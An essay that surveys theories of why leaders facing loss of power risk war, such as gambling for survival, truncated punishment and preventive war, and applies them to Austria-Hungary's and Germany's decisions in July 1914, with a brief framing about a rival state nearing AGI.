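# Leaders Who Risk War to Save Their Rule, and What a Rival's AGI Would Change

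## How a bad war can be a good bet for a leader

Political scientists have long asked why leaders who expect to lose power sometimes start wars that their countries would be wiser to avoid. They and historians argue over cases such as Austria-Hungary in 1914, Argentina in 1982 and Russia in 2022. A future leader might consider such a war if a rival state came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. He might conclude that his rule, or even his country, would not survive the rival's success. Whether he attacked would depend on what he stood to lose by waiting and how much of it a war could save.

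War is hard to explain because it is a wasteful way to settle a dispute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that states A and B both want a province that yields 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in all. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 10. A expects 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and B expects 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) took this as the central puzzle about war, and the economists Baliga and Sjostrom still start from it: the balance of power and the value of the territory cannot explain a war by themselves, because the two sides could have taken both into account and bargained instead.

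Fearon listed three kinds of explanation for war. First, leaders may be irrational. Second, they may enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Third, rational leaders who act for their states may still fail to reach a bargain. His article pursued the third, though he thought the second very important in practice. In *The Political Economy of Warfare*, Glaeser (2006) built a theory on the second and called it an agency problem, because the politician acts on the nation's behalf but can raise his own chance of political success through a war that hurts the nation. He may come out ahead if he keeps his office, even if a hundred thousand soldiers die, and a compromise that is good for everyone else is bad for him if it gets him hanged.

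### What a leader loses with his office

A leader's incentive to risk war depends at least as much on how he would lose office as on how likely he is to lose it. Regular removal means losing office by the country's own rules, such as through an election, a term limit or retirement. A prime minister who loses an election usually returns to private life. Forcible removal means losing office through a coup, a revolt, an assassination or a foreign invasion, and it usually brings exile, prison or death. Chiozza and Goemans (2011), in *Leaders and International Conflict*, argue that a leader who expects forcible removal has much to gain and little to lose from a conflict, and that the reverse is true for one who expects regular removal. They report statistical support for the argument.

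Exile has been a milder outcome for leaders forced from power. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines retired to Hawaii, Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to the French Riviera and Idi Amin of Uganda to a villa in Saudi Arabia. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, calls this a "golden parachute" that rulers are now less able to rely on. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya fought to the death in 2011 although, as Krcmaric notes elsewhere, several states had offered him sanctuary. Some commentators attributed his choice to the threat of international prosecution.

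A ruler in this position struggles to make a deal with his opponents at home because neither side can trust the other to keep it. He could offer them reforms, a share of power or his own retirement in a year's time, and many of them would prefer any of these to a civil war. But he makes the offer because he is weak, and once the crisis passes he will command the police and the army again and nothing will hold him to it. His opponents therefore have reason to finish him while they can. They may promise him safety if he steps down, but he would have to give up his guards first and rely on the promise afterwards. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it once it grows stronger.

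### Gambling for survival

A leader who expects to fall and can get no deal at home may see victory abroad as the only way left to stay in power. He picks a conflict in which victory would bring prestige, or territory and money to pay his supporters, and hopes his enemies will then find him too strong to remove. If he loses the war, he falls, as he expected to anyway. This is called gambling for survival, or gambling for resurrection.

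Invented numbers make the logic plain. Say that a leader's army would win a war with probability 0.3. He keeps his office with probability 0.9 after a victory and 0.1 after a defeat. War then gives him an overall chance of

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

If peace gives the leader a 20% chance of staying in office, he fights a war that his country will probably lose. He would avoid the same war if peace gave him a 90% chance.

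Defeat lowers the secure leader's chance of keeping power from 0.9 to 0.1, but it lowers the doomed leader's only from 0.2 to 0.1. This is called truncated punishment, because the doomed leader is already so likely to be ruined that defeat can make his prospects only a little worse. Victory would raise his chance from 0.2 to 0.9, so with these numbers he should accept any war that he has better than a one-in-eight chance of winning. A leader whose chance in peace is 0.5 would want better than even odds of winning, and the leader at 0.9 has nothing to gain even from certain victory.

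A desperate leader can gain from a war he will probably lose, but only if victory would make his hold on power much safer. Suppose his enemies at home would be nearly as strong after a victory as before it, so that winning leaves him with a 0.3 chance of keeping power instead of 0.9. War then gives him a 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.16 chance overall, which is less than the 0.2 he has in peace. He will probably lose power either way, but he is better off not fighting.

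What happens to a leader after he leaves office also affects whether war is a good bet. Give office a value of 1, a safe retirement 0.6, and prison or death 0. Suppose a president has a 0.2 chance of winning the next election and can retire safely if he loses it. Peace is then worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 to him. Starting a war would give him a 0.34 chance of keeping office. If he would go to prison whenever he lost office after starting a war, war is worth 0.34, so he chooses peace, although he is just as likely to lose his job as the doomed ruler above. But if he could retire safely even after a lost war, war would be worth 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.6, or about 0.74, and he too would be tempted to start one. So regular removal restrains a leader only where a disastrous war would put his safe retirement at risk.

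The same arithmetic applies to exile. Suppose the doomed ruler can have a comfortable life abroad if he loses office without starting a war. He should then choose peace if he values that life more than 0.175 times as much as office, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.175 = 0.34, the value of going to war. The offer does much less to deter him if it stays open after a defeat, because it then makes losing a war less bad for him too.

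Goemans, in *War and Punishment* (2000), used this reasoning to explain which governments keep fighting wars that they are losing. Democracies prefer to withdraw to appease the public, and dictatorships withdraw so that their enemies at home do not overthrow them. Leaders of mixed regimes, in which several groups compete but much of the population has no access to power, see little added risk in fighting on and hoping that the war turns in their favor. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) models a similar situation. Citizens in the model know less than the executive about whether a war is wise, so they judge him by its outcome and remove him if it goes badly. The threat of removal deters reckless interventions, but it also leads an executive whose war is failing to keep fighting even when a well-informed citizen would stop, because he would lose his job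 if he stopped. This executive is already at war. Extending the argument to a leader who starts a war requires assuming that he can foresee that peace will ruin him as surely as a lost war would.

### Where the appetite for risk comes from

The simple gamble takes the chances of survival as given. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, derived them from domestic politics. In their model the outcome of a dispute is a number *x* between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best result for the leader's country. The leader depends on a selectorate, the group of *n* people whose support decides whether he stays. Each member backs him with a probability *s*(*x*) that rises as the outcome improves, and he keeps office if more than half of them do. Office is worth 1 to him and removal 0, and he cares about nothing else. Goemans and Fey approximate his chance of survival as

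Φ[√*n* (*s*(*x*) − ½)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Plotted against *x*, the chance of survival makes an S. Near the bottom the curve is flat, since a leader with little support falls whether the result is bad or terrible. It climbs steeply around the point where he has half the selectorate behind him and flattens again at the top. A leader on the lower part of the S gains from risk, and one on the upper part does better to avoid it. The same cautious man can therefore behave like a gambler when his support drops.

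Goemans and Fey then let leaders choose gambles, meaning any spread of outcomes with the same average as the outcome they currently face. A daring naval strategy or a thinned-out front would count. A leader's best gamble has two possible outcomes, one bad and one just good enough to keep him in power. To simplify the S into a sharp threshold, suppose that he survives with anything above 0.5 and is heading for a certain 0.3, which would remove him from power. If he instead takes a 0.6 chance of an outcome just above 0.5 and a 0.4 chance of 0, the average for his country is still about 0.3, but he survives with a probability of nearly 0.6. Now suppose that the war destroys a third of the country's average, reducing it to 0.2. The same kind of gamble still gives him a survival chance of nearly 0.4, compared with none if he accepts the 0.3, even though it leaves his country worse off on average.

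Truncated punishment follows from this curve because all outcomes below the threshold have nearly the same value to the leader. Total defeat is therefore hardly worse for him than a disappointing settlement. Goemans and Fey assume this by giving every removal from office a value of 0. As an extension, they suggest that leaders removed after a total defeat might meet a much worse fate than those removed after a moderate one. If so, the curve would drop further at the bottom, and the gamble would be somewhat less attractive.

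A foreign opponent could in principle prevent the gamble by offering the weak leader terms good enough to save him. In the model, one leader can make an offer and the other can accept it or gamble. But the stronger leader has a selectorate of his own. If the weak leader's supporters demand so much that satisfying them would endanger the stronger leader, he prefers to let the weak leader gamble. If they would settle for less, the two sides make peace. Everyone in this model knows everything relevant, unlike in Downs and Rocke's, where the gamble depends on citizens' ignorance. Here the gamble happens because the weak leader's selectorate cannot commit to sparing a leader who started from a weak position. It would do better if it could, but once the bad result arrives it has no reason to keep him.

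The model assumes that leaders can choose any gamble they like and that only one side can make an offer, which limits how well it applies to real crises. Goemans and Fey acknowledge both simplifications and expect the main result to hold without them. That is plausible for the general point about risk, but less clear for a particular leader, who may find no war with a decent chance of saving him.

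### Fighting, rallying and striking early

A ruler can also gain from a war he does not win. In this mechanism, called "fighting for survival," the fighting itself weakens his domestic enemies. The war can send disloyal regiments away from the capital, give him a pretext to arrest rivals, or let his army destroy rebels who shelter across the border. He therefore doesn't need any particular chance of victory, as long as the war weakens his enemies at home before it goes wrong.

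The usual example is Amin's attack on Tanzania in 1978. Part of his army mutinied, loyal troops pursued the mutineers across the border, and Ugandan forces then occupied a strip of Tanzanian land. Accounts of the first days differ, and Amin had claimed the land before, so the pursuit may not fully explain the attack. But the attack made some sense as a way to deal with the mutineers, even if Uganda could never have beaten Tanzania. It failed because Tanzania's army and Ugandan dissidents marched on Kampala in 1979, and Amin fled without a last stand.

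Diversionary war is the older and broader idea that leaders start conflicts to rally the public or distract it from trouble at home. The usual explanation relies on patriotic feeling, but Glaeser's model works without emotion. Citizens have seen how well the incumbent handles a war but don't know how well his challenger would. This hardly matters in peacetime, but changing leaders becomes risky once a war begins, so people who dislike the incumbent may keep him anyway. In the model, he starts a war if his known ability as a war leader exceeds a threshold, which is lower when the rewards of office are high and when he is otherwise unpopular. A capable commander who governs badly at home therefore has the strongest motive. Dictators have a stronger motive than elected leaders because they gain more from office, and their control of the media makes it easier to portray a foreign country as a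 threat.

One objection is that the public will punish the leader later, when the war's damage becomes clear. Glaeser excludes this by assumption and concedes that leaders with longer horizons would be less inclined to start such wars. The objection applies most to a leader who expects to be in power in five years, since one who expects a coup next month may not care what voters later think of the war.

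The historical evidence is mixed. Glaeser thinks that, given the unrest Napoleon III faced in France in 1870, even the Franco-Prussian War, which cost him his throne, does not seem an irrational gamble. For American wars between 1896 and 1975, he found no solid evidence that incumbents were especially warlike to improve their electoral chances, and he concluded that the practice occurs mainly in dictatorships. Much of the older statistical work is poorly suited to the question. Chiozza and Goemans (2004) pointed out in *Avoiding Diversionary Targets* that most studies analyzed countries instead of leaders, and that almost none allowed for insecurity and conflict each affecting the other.

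Preventive war has a different cause. A state attacks now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Fearon showed that the rival's growth does not explain the war by itself, since the rising state could offer the declining one concessions in return for peace. Such a deal fails because of a commitment problem between the states. In the example of A and B and their province, A can win today with probability 0.6, so war now is worth 50 to it. After one year B will have grown so strong that A's chance drops to 0.2. The province will then be worth 90 over its remaining nine years, and B could expect 0.8 × 90 − 10 = 62 from a war, so B will leave A at most 28. Even if B handed over the entire first year's yield of 10, peace would bring A at most 38. B would promise more today to avoid an attack, but no court or police force could enforce the promise, and in a year B will have no reason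 to keep it.

That calculation doesn't depend on the leader's hold on power. A popular president who expected ten more years in office could reach the same answer, and his citizens might agree with him. But a leader can fear a rival's growth and a coup at the same time. Outsiders then find it very hard to tell which fear moved him, partly because a leader trying to save himself has good reason to say he is protecting the country.

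### The leader, the regime and the state

It therefore matters whether the leader, the regime or the state is in danger. A regime is the group and the institutions that hold power in a state. It can outlive a leader, and it can fall while the state survives. Amin's war ended his rule and his regime, but Uganda remained a country and Amin lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia until he died.

Goemans and Fey's own historical case is about a regime. By the end of 1916, Germany's leaders doubted that they could win the First World War. Britain's new prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded full reparation and an end to the power of the Prussian military caste. The German commanders wanted unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking merchant ships without warning. They expected it to bring the United States into the war, but hoped to force Britain to negotiate before American help could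 arrive. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg had resisted it as a gamble with Germany's existence. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, they asked him where he expected to be by autumn without the submarines. On 9 January 1917, the Emperor and his advisers approved the plan.

Goemans and Fey argue that Germany's ruling elite needed land and war indemnities to reward the population for its sacrifices because it would not grant political reform. British leaders also faced pressure from their working class, but they could extend the vote, and did so in 1918. The historian Hans Gatzke, whom Goemans and Fey cite, judged that most beneficiaries of the German monarchy found the loss of their privileges at least as threatening as their country's defeat.

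There is strong evidence that these men knew the risk. Their motive is harder to prove, since a general who cared only for Germany and thought it was losing might also have tried the submarines. Goemans and Fey answer that Germany's demands that winter were meant more to reward the population than to protect the country against a future attack. The German government was even willing to restore Belgium, on conditions and over the army's objections, in return for colonies of little military use. The argument is fair, but it rests on one case, which they chose because its gamble had such large consequences, and the men in it were already at war.

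An argument about one of these dangers does not carry over to the others, because each threatens different people. When only the leader is in danger, the generals and ministers who must carry out his war can often save themselves by abandoning him. A defence minister who expects to keep his post under the next president has little reason to support the current one's gamble. The theory therefore works best for a leader who can order a war alone, or whose colleagues would fall with him. When the regime is in danger, a whole cabinet may favour the gamble. But a regime also has options that a leader trying to save himself lacks, such as replacing the leader or appeasing the opposition with reforms, if it can make them credible.

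When a state is in danger, its citizens also have a stake, and the agency problem between them and their leader may disappear. An attack could then serve the country's interest, as in Fearon's account of preventive war, and even a leader who is secure in office might order it. Truncated punishment would have to apply to the whole country, which is a much stronger condition because peace would have to be so ruinous for its people that losing a war could hardly make things worse. Evidence that leaders who fear a coup start more conflicts does not show that this condition ever holds, or that a secure leader of a declining state would attack. A threat to the state may not endanger the leader personally if he can go into comfortable exile.

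## Austria-Hungary and Germany in July 1914

Emperor Franz Joseph of Austria-Hungary approved a war against Serbia in the summer of 1914. *Austria-Hungary and the First World War* (Sked, 2014) notes that he was well aware that Russia would probably join it. He was 83 and had reigned since 1848. Nobody was trying to overthrow him, and he faced neither an election nor a plot among his generals, but he and his ministers feared for the state and its ruling Habsburg dynasty.

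In Austria-Hungary, a danger to the dynasty was nearly always a danger to the state. Austria and Hungary each had a parliament and a prime minister but shared a monarch, an army and a foreign minister. About a dozen nationalities lived under Habsburg rule, with no common language and little to unite them apart from the dynasty. Austria-Hungary was unlikely to outlive the Habsburgs in the way that Uganda outlived Amin's regime.

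The ministers worried most about the southern provinces, where Serbs, Croats and other South Slavs lived beside independent Serbia. Serbia had nearly doubled its territory in the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, and its population had grown from 3 million to 4.5 million, according to Mombauer's article on the July Crisis in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Its government hoped to unite more Serbs with the country, and many of them were Habsburg subjects, including some in Bosnia, which the monarchy had annexed in 1908.

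### The murder and the mission to Berlin

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo. Princip and his fellow conspirators had trained in Belgrade, the Serbian capital, and carried weapons from a Serbian state arsenal. They had help from the Black Hand, a secret society of nationalist officers whose members included the head of Serbian military intelligence, Dragutin Dimitrijević. The Serbian government had not approved the plot. Officials in Vienna blamed Serbia at once, although they had little evidence and did not know of Dimitrijević's role.

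The next day Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the chief of the general staff, demanded immediate mobilization. He thought the monarchy had already missed a good opportunity for war with Serbia in 1909. The foreign minister, Count Leopold Berchtold, agreed that the moment had come to settle the Serbian question, but he first considered milder steps, such as demanding that Serbia dissolve certain organizations and dismiss its chief of police. He also needed to know what Germany would do. Russia regarded itself as the protector of the Slavs, and the monarchy would have struggled to fight both Serbia and Russia without Germany.

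Germany's position was unclear at first. Its ambassador in Vienna, Heinrich von Tschirschky, used every opportunity to warn against hasty steps. Emperor Wilhelm II wrote angrily in the margin of Tschirschky's report that nobody had authorized the ambassador to do this, and that the Serbs had to be dealt with soon. Tschirschky then stopped urging caution.

On 5 July Count Alexander von Hoyos, a young diplomat who worked closely with Berchtold, brought a memorandum and a letter from Franz Joseph to Berlin. Kronenbitter (2017), in *Austria-Hungary's Decision for War in 1914*, places Berchtold among a group of diplomats willing to wage war. The younger ones hoped a more forceful foreign policy would give the monarchy new strength. Leopold von Andrian-Werburg, a diplomat who shared this view, later wrote that he agreed with "the basic idea that only a war could save Austria." He was also sure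 Serbia, Romania and Russia would otherwise have forced a war on the monarchy within two or three years, when the monarchy would have been much harder to defend.

Wilhelm told the Austro-Hungarian ambassador that his country could rely on Germany's full support and should not delay. He expected Russia to be hostile, but said he had been prepared for this for years and that Germany would stand by its ally even in a war with Russia. His chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, gave the same assurance, which historians call the "blank cheque." It meant that Russia would have to fight Germany as well if it intervened, so the ministers in Vienna could treat a Russian war as a risk worth taking, even though the promise made Russia no less likely to intervene.

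### The ministers meet on 7 July

Two days later Berchtold convened the ministers Austria and Hungary shared, along with the prime minister of each. The minutes, *Protokoll des zu Wien am 7. Juli 1914 abgehaltenen Ministerrates*, which Komjáthy edited, are unusually good evidence of what they argued. Hoyos, who wrote them, had just returned from Berlin and was hardly neutral. But István Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister and the only minister who opposed an immediate war, reviewed the fair copy and corrected his own remarks.

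The meeting's official subject was the disorder in Bosnia. Berchtold proposed that they first decide whether the time had come to make Serbia harmless for good. He admitted that a war with Serbia could lead to one with Russia. But he believed Russia was patiently building a league of Balkan states, including Romania, to turn against the monarchy at a suitable moment, so the monarchy's position would keep getting worse. He argued that its own South Slavs and Romanians would take inaction as weakness and be drawn more strongly to Serbia and Romania. He concluded that a reckoning with Serbia could stop this process now but not later.

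This was an argument for preventive war. Berchtold feared both a stronger Russia and what the monarchy's own subjects would conclude if it did not act.

The Austrian prime minister, Count Karl Stürgkh, was blunter about the internal danger, saying that he would regard the South Slav provinces as lost if nothing happened. He relied on the view of General Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, that no measures inside the province would work without a heavy blow against Serbia. He also feared that Germany's support would become less certain if the monarchy hesitated. If the ministers began with diplomacy for the sake of appearances, he wanted them to firmly intend that it end in war.

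Leon von Biliński, the common finance minister, who administered Bosnia, told his colleagues that people there were saying King Peter of Serbia would come and liberate them. Anti-Serb riots in Sarajevo after the murder had embittered the Serb population so much that officials could no longer tell who was loyal. He thought only a final decision about whether the idea of a Greater Serbia had a future could resolve this. The war minister, Alexander von Krobatin, wanted to fight at once because he expected the military balance to shift heavily against the monarchy later. He suggested mobilizing only against Serbia at first and waiting to see whether Russia responded. Russian border units were below full strength because many soldiers were on leave for the harvest.

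Tisza accepted that war had become more likely, but he denied that the monarchy had to fight now. He wanted to present Serbia with demands that were hard but possible to meet. If Serbia accepted them, the monarchy would have a striking diplomatic success, and if it refused, he too would support war. Even then, he argued, the monarchy could make Serbia smaller but should not destroy it, because Russia would fight to the death to prevent that. As Hungarian prime minister, he would never agree to annexing Serbian land.

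Tisza also saw the future differently from his colleagues. He thought Bulgaria and Turkey might join the monarchy's alliance and force Romania back into line. Trouble in Asia might distract Russia, and a recovered Bulgaria might attack Serbia in revenge. He also believed that France's low birth rate was weakening the country, which would let Germany spare more troops against Russia. In Bosnia, he thought a thorough reform of the administration could do much of what his colleagues expected from a war. He pointed out that six or seven men known to the police had stood along the archduke's route with bombs and revolvers, and not one officer had noticed them.

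Berchtold replied that Russia's population growth far outweighed France's relative decline. He granted that some of Tisza's hopes might come true but feared there was no time to wait for them. He also rejected seeking another diplomatic victory. The monarchy had prevailed in the crisis over the annexation of Bosnia, in the creation of an independent Albania and in the autumn of 1913, when Serbia gave way to an ultimatum. Each success had raised its standing for a while, but relations with Serbia had only become more tense.

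The most important disagreement at the meeting was between Berchtold and Tisza, over whether Austria-Hungary's position would worsen with time if it stayed at peace. In the simple gamble described earlier, a leader accepts a risky war because peace offers him so little. Berchtold applied that reasoning to a state, and Tisza answered that its prospects in peace were much better than his colleagues thought. Nobody could prove either forecast, but a mistaken decision to wait, unlike one to start a European war, could be reconsidered in a year.

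By the end of the morning everyone except Tisza agreed that a diplomatic victory would be worthless, even if it humiliated Serbia. They wanted to make demands so extreme that they could expect Serbia to refuse, opening the way to a military solution. Tisza got them to agree that the monarchy would mobilize only after Serbia had rejected its demands and received an ultimatum. He accepted that the demands could be very hard, as long as nobody could see that the ministers meant them to be unacceptable. He also insisted on reading the text before it was sent and hinted that he would resign if the others ignored him.

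### From Tisza's consent to the declaration of war

Tisza could have caused serious trouble, since he led the government of half the monarchy. On 1 July he starkly warned the emperor against the foreign ministry's plans for war, but by the middle of the month he had given way. Rauchensteiner (2014), in *The First World War*, follows the historians Norman Stone and F. R. Bridge in treating Hoyos's mission as a key factor in Tisza's gradual conversion. The German government had no sympathy for his caution. When Wilhelm read on 10 July that Tisza wanted the monarchy to behave like gentlemen, he added a contemptuous remark about doing so with assassins (*Kaiser Wilhelm on Austria's Ultimatum, July 1914*).

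Tisza had never opposed war with Serbia in principle. According to Kronenbitter, he and Franz Joseph had both supported a warlike course since the autumn of 1913. In July Tisza objected to the timing, the pretext and the aims. German support partly answered his objection to the timing, and an ultimatum answered his objection to the pretext. He kept his position on the aims, and at the next council on 19 July he again pressed his colleagues to declare that they had no plans of conquest.

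The ministers settled the ultimatum's text on 14 July. Berchtold told the emperor that it was so severe that war would probably result. They delayed sending it, partly because many soldiers were on harvest leave, and recalling them would have aroused suspicion and endangered the harvest. The French president, Raymond Poincaré, was also about to visit St Petersburg, and Berchtold feared that Poincaré and the tsar would be more likely to join a war if they could discuss the ultimatum in person. The ministers therefore waited until Poincaré was leaving for home by sea. Rauchensteiner recounts that Berchtold suggested that Conrad and Krobatin go on holiday to keep up the appearance of calm.

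The ministers took these precautions to reduce the chance that Russia would fight, but they were not prepared to give up the war against Serbia if it did. In Kronenbitter's judgment, a proper assessment of the European risks had given way to a narrow concern with short-term stability at home and with whether Germany would keep its promise.

On 23 July Austria-Hungary's envoy in Belgrade, Wladimir Giesl, gave Serbia an ultimatum with a forty-eight-hour deadline. It required Serbia to suppress hostile publications, dissolve a nationalist organization, remove anti-Habsburg teaching materials, dismiss officers and officials who had spread propaganda, and arrest two men implicated by the investigation. Serbia also had to cooperate with Austro-Hungarian agencies against subversive movements within Serbia. Giesl had been told to break off relations however the Serbs responded. They accepted nearly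 everything on paper, in careful and sometimes evasive language, but Giesl left Belgrade when the deadline passed.

The demand for Austro-Hungarian involvement in Serbia raises the question of whether a peaceful settlement was possible. Berchtold's best argument was that Serbia had given in before and the agitation had continued. This is the kind of commitment problem Fearon described, because a Serbian promise was worth little unless someone could check that Serbia kept it. The historian Christopher Clark, whom Sked quotes, complains that Serbia's friends would not allow the monarchy any way to monitor and enforce such a promise. But an investigation by foreign officials would have seriously intruded on Serbian sovereignty. It would also have led to Dimitrijević and shown that the government had known of the plot beforehand.

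Sked replies that the ministers were counting on Serbia to reject these demands. This weakens Clark's defence considerably, because a government that wants an enforceable agreement looks for terms the other side can accept. Berchtold and his colleagues may have been right that Serbian promises were unreliable, but they had decided on 7 July that a purely diplomatic success would be useless.

The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, concluded from the ultimatum that war was unavoidable, and his government began preliminary military measures on 26 July. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, repeatedly proposed a conference. Even Wilhelm thought, after reading the Serbian reply, that every reason for war had gone. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July and bombarded Belgrade. By 1 August Germany was at war with Russia. Britain entered the war on 4 August, after German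 troops invaded Belgium.

Historians still disagree about how to divide responsibility for the war. Sean McMeekin, whose account Sked summarizes, blames Russia's early military preparations and argues that Austria-Hungary had little wish to fight Russia. He is probably right about Austria-Hungary's wishes, but its ministers discussed war with Russia on 7 July and went ahead anyway. Mombauer accepts that every great power made choices that contributed to the war, but she distinguishes the governments in Vienna and Berlin, which created the crisis, from those in St Petersburg, Paris and London, which reacted to it.

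### Whether fear of collapse drove the decision

Beller (2018), in *1914–1918*, a chapter from his history of the monarchy, argues that the emperor and his advisers feared losing prestige abroad and at home, especially among South Slavs who wanted to leave the monarchy, and thought the state might break up if they did nothing. Rauchensteiner goes further, writing that few countries have so clearly meant to escape domestic conflicts by projecting them outwards in a war.

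Sked rejects this explanation. He divides historians of the question into two schools. The first, mainly American, holds that the dynasty's failure to reform drove it into war to save itself from its nationalities. The second, mainly British and including Sked, holds that the nationality question was irrelevant in 1914 and that the monarchy fought over foreign policy and dynastic honour. Sked argues that Franz Joseph had already lost the leadership of both Italy and Germany to military challengers, had learned to live with the united countries, and could have done the same with a larger Serbia. He considers the decision to go to war explicable but hardly rational, given how unprepared the army was and how likely a world war was to follow.

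He can also point to a large body of recent research that puts much more weight on the nationalities' loyalty, and finds less of a crisis, than earlier accounts did. Many people were politically apathetic or willing to compromise, some voted across ethnic lines, and schools, military service and affection for the old emperor helped keep the monarchy together. If this research is right, the state was in much less danger than its ministers believed.

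But the ministers acted on their beliefs, and the minutes are strong evidence against Sked's claim that the nationality question was irrelevant. Berchtold, Stürgkh, Biliński and Krobatin all brought up the effect of inaction on the South Slavs. Stürgkh said that the monarchy's interests, prestige and existence should decide the matter, and then predicted the loss of its South Slav provinces.

Their words do not show that they feared the collapse of the whole state, however. They spoke mainly about Serbs, other South Slavs and Romanians, who might be drawn to neighbouring kingdoms. Their argument that morning did not concern the Czechs or Poles. Stürgkh, who came closest to predicting collapse, spoke of losing provinces. One could reasonably expect the loss of Bosnia to encourage other provinces to leave, but he did not make that argument.

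Some of the evidence for the internal danger also came from people with an interest in blaming Serbia. Potiorek had been responsible for the thin security in Sarajevo, and his failures mattered less if no measures inside Bosnia could have worked. Biliński likewise had apparently not taken seriously a Serbian warning about the visit. The two men did not necessarily invent the danger, since according to Biliński, Potiorek had been saying for two years that the monarchy would have to fight Serbia to keep Bosnia. But Tisza was right to ask whether competent police and administration might have been a better remedy, and his colleagues did not really answer him.

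The ministers on 7 July saw Serbia as a cause of the unrest and wanted to remove it. They were not arguing for a diversionary war, although Rauchensteiner's phrase about projecting conflicts outwards may suggest one. Their plan required a victory, as gambling for survival does, so "fighting for survival" does not describe it. Fighting without winning would not have helped them against the South Slav movement. If Serbia had survived undefeated, the monarchy would have looked even weaker to the people whose loyalty it doubted.

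The fear of losing prestige was therefore also a fear for the monarchy's survival at home. Kronenbitter reports a widespread belief that setbacks abroad would undermine the legitimacy of Habsburg rule at home, and he considers it obsolete to ask whether domestic or foreign policy came first. He also warns against treating the military and diplomatic arguments as pretexts. The men in charge had fairly little contact with domestic politics, thought in terms of service to the monarch, and understood that the monarchy depended on the balance of power and on its allies.

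Kronenbitter adds that the generals and diplomats depended on Austria-Hungary's status as a great power. This leaves room for a weaker version of the agency problem, in which these men had more to lose from decline than most of the people they sent to fight. A peasant in Bohemia might have lived just as well in a weaker monarchy that had accepted a larger Serbia, but an ambassador or a general would have lost much of his importance. No one at the council cited his own career, and most of the participants probably could not have separated their careers from the good of the state.

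### What had changed since 1912 and 1913

The nationality question was not new in 1914, so it cannot by itself explain why war came that summer. In the winter of 1912–13, Serbia's victories in the First Balkan War had already made the southern provinces look less secure, and the monarchy came close to a confrontation with Russia. Even Franz Ferdinand, usually the strongest opponent of war with Serbia, briefly supported it. The government then sought an agreement with the tsar, and Kronenbitter thinks this was probably because Germany was reluctant to support military action.

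In the autumn of 1913 the monarchy sent Serbia an ultimatum, and the Serbs complied. This case is less useful as an example of restraint, since Serbia's concession left the monarchy nothing to fight about. The ministers learned from it that an ultimatum could make Serbia comply without making the monarchy safer. Biliński claimed that the episode had increased hatred of Austria in Bosnia. To avoid the same outcome in 1914, the ministers wrote demands that they expected the Serbs to refuse.

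German support is the clearest difference between the winter crisis and July 1914. Kronenbitter argues that it dramatically improved the monarchy's strategic odds. But Biliński told the council that Tschirschky, the German ambassador, had already given him firm assurances of German help in November 1912. Tschirschky may have meant only that Germany would honour the alliance in an emergency. In July 1914 the Germans promised their support in advance and urged the monarchy to act at once, and Stürgkh thought Tisza should give this great weight.

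The experience of 1912–13 also made the ministers doubt that Germany would remain firm. When Germany suggested negotiations at the end of July 1914, the ministers took this seriously because it resembled Germany's earlier efforts to calm things down. Stürgkh had used the same doubt on 7 July as a reason to hurry. An uncertain ally can thus encourage a war if a government believes that the ally's support is available now but may soon disappear.

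Other things had changed besides German support. Before Sarajevo, Berchtold had rejected demands for a preventive war, and Franz Ferdinand had helped him resist the advocates of war. The murder removed Franz Ferdinand and gave the monarchy a grievance that other governments recognized. The emperor and Tisza had also become more willing to fight, and military preparations had improved. Kronenbitter follows Samuel Williamson in arguing that repeated crises had taught most of the elite that only force would help.

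Because so much had changed since 1912, one cannot say how much German support alone contributed to the decision for war. It was probably necessary, since the ministers had judged the Russian danger serious enough to consult Berlin before choosing a course, and the German promise helped win over Tisza. But Germany did not have to push them. They had wanted a war with Serbia for some time, and the promise gave them a fair hope of surviving Russian intervention if they started one. Fear for the southern provinces helps explain why they wanted the war, and the changes since 1912 help explain its timing.

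### Berlin's reasons

In July 1914, Germany's leaders mainly feared Russia and did not fear that their own state would break up. They expected Russia's army to grow and its railways to improve until Germany could no longer win a war in the east while France, and perhaps Britain, threatened it in the west. They thought they could still win if war came soon. Their military advisers had repeatedly recommended war "the sooner the better," and Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had urged the foreign ministry to seize any opportunity for a preventive war.

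Bethmann was more cautious than Moltke. In June 1914 he rejected the idea of provoking a war. In July he accepted the risk of one, but he also saw an advantage if Russia backed down. If the tsar refused to fight, or a worried France advised him against it, Bethmann hoped to break up the Entente, the grouping of Russia, France and Britain. Either way, Germany would have defeated Russia before it became too strong.

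Austria-Hungary and Germany supported the same ultimatum to Serbia for partly different reasons. Berchtold's colleagues considered a diplomatic triumph worthless because they thought an undefeated Serbia would keep stirring up the empire's subjects. Bethmann was worried about the strength of a hostile coalition, and a diplomatic triumph could solve much of that problem without war, because Russia might lose its allies' confidence if it abandoned Serbia.

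In the 1960s, the German historian Fritz Fischer made Germany's role the centre of the debate. As Clark summarizes his thesis, the Germans chose war and even planned it in advance, hoping to escape their isolation and make a bid for world power. Clark rejects the thesis but believes a diluted version still dominates studies of Germany's road to war. Fischer and several historians who followed him also stressed domestic causes. The Social Democrats, a socialist workers' party, had become the largest party in the German parliament in 1912. In their view, the landowners, industrialists and officials who ran the country hoped a successful war would unite the nation behind the monarchy and contain the socialists.

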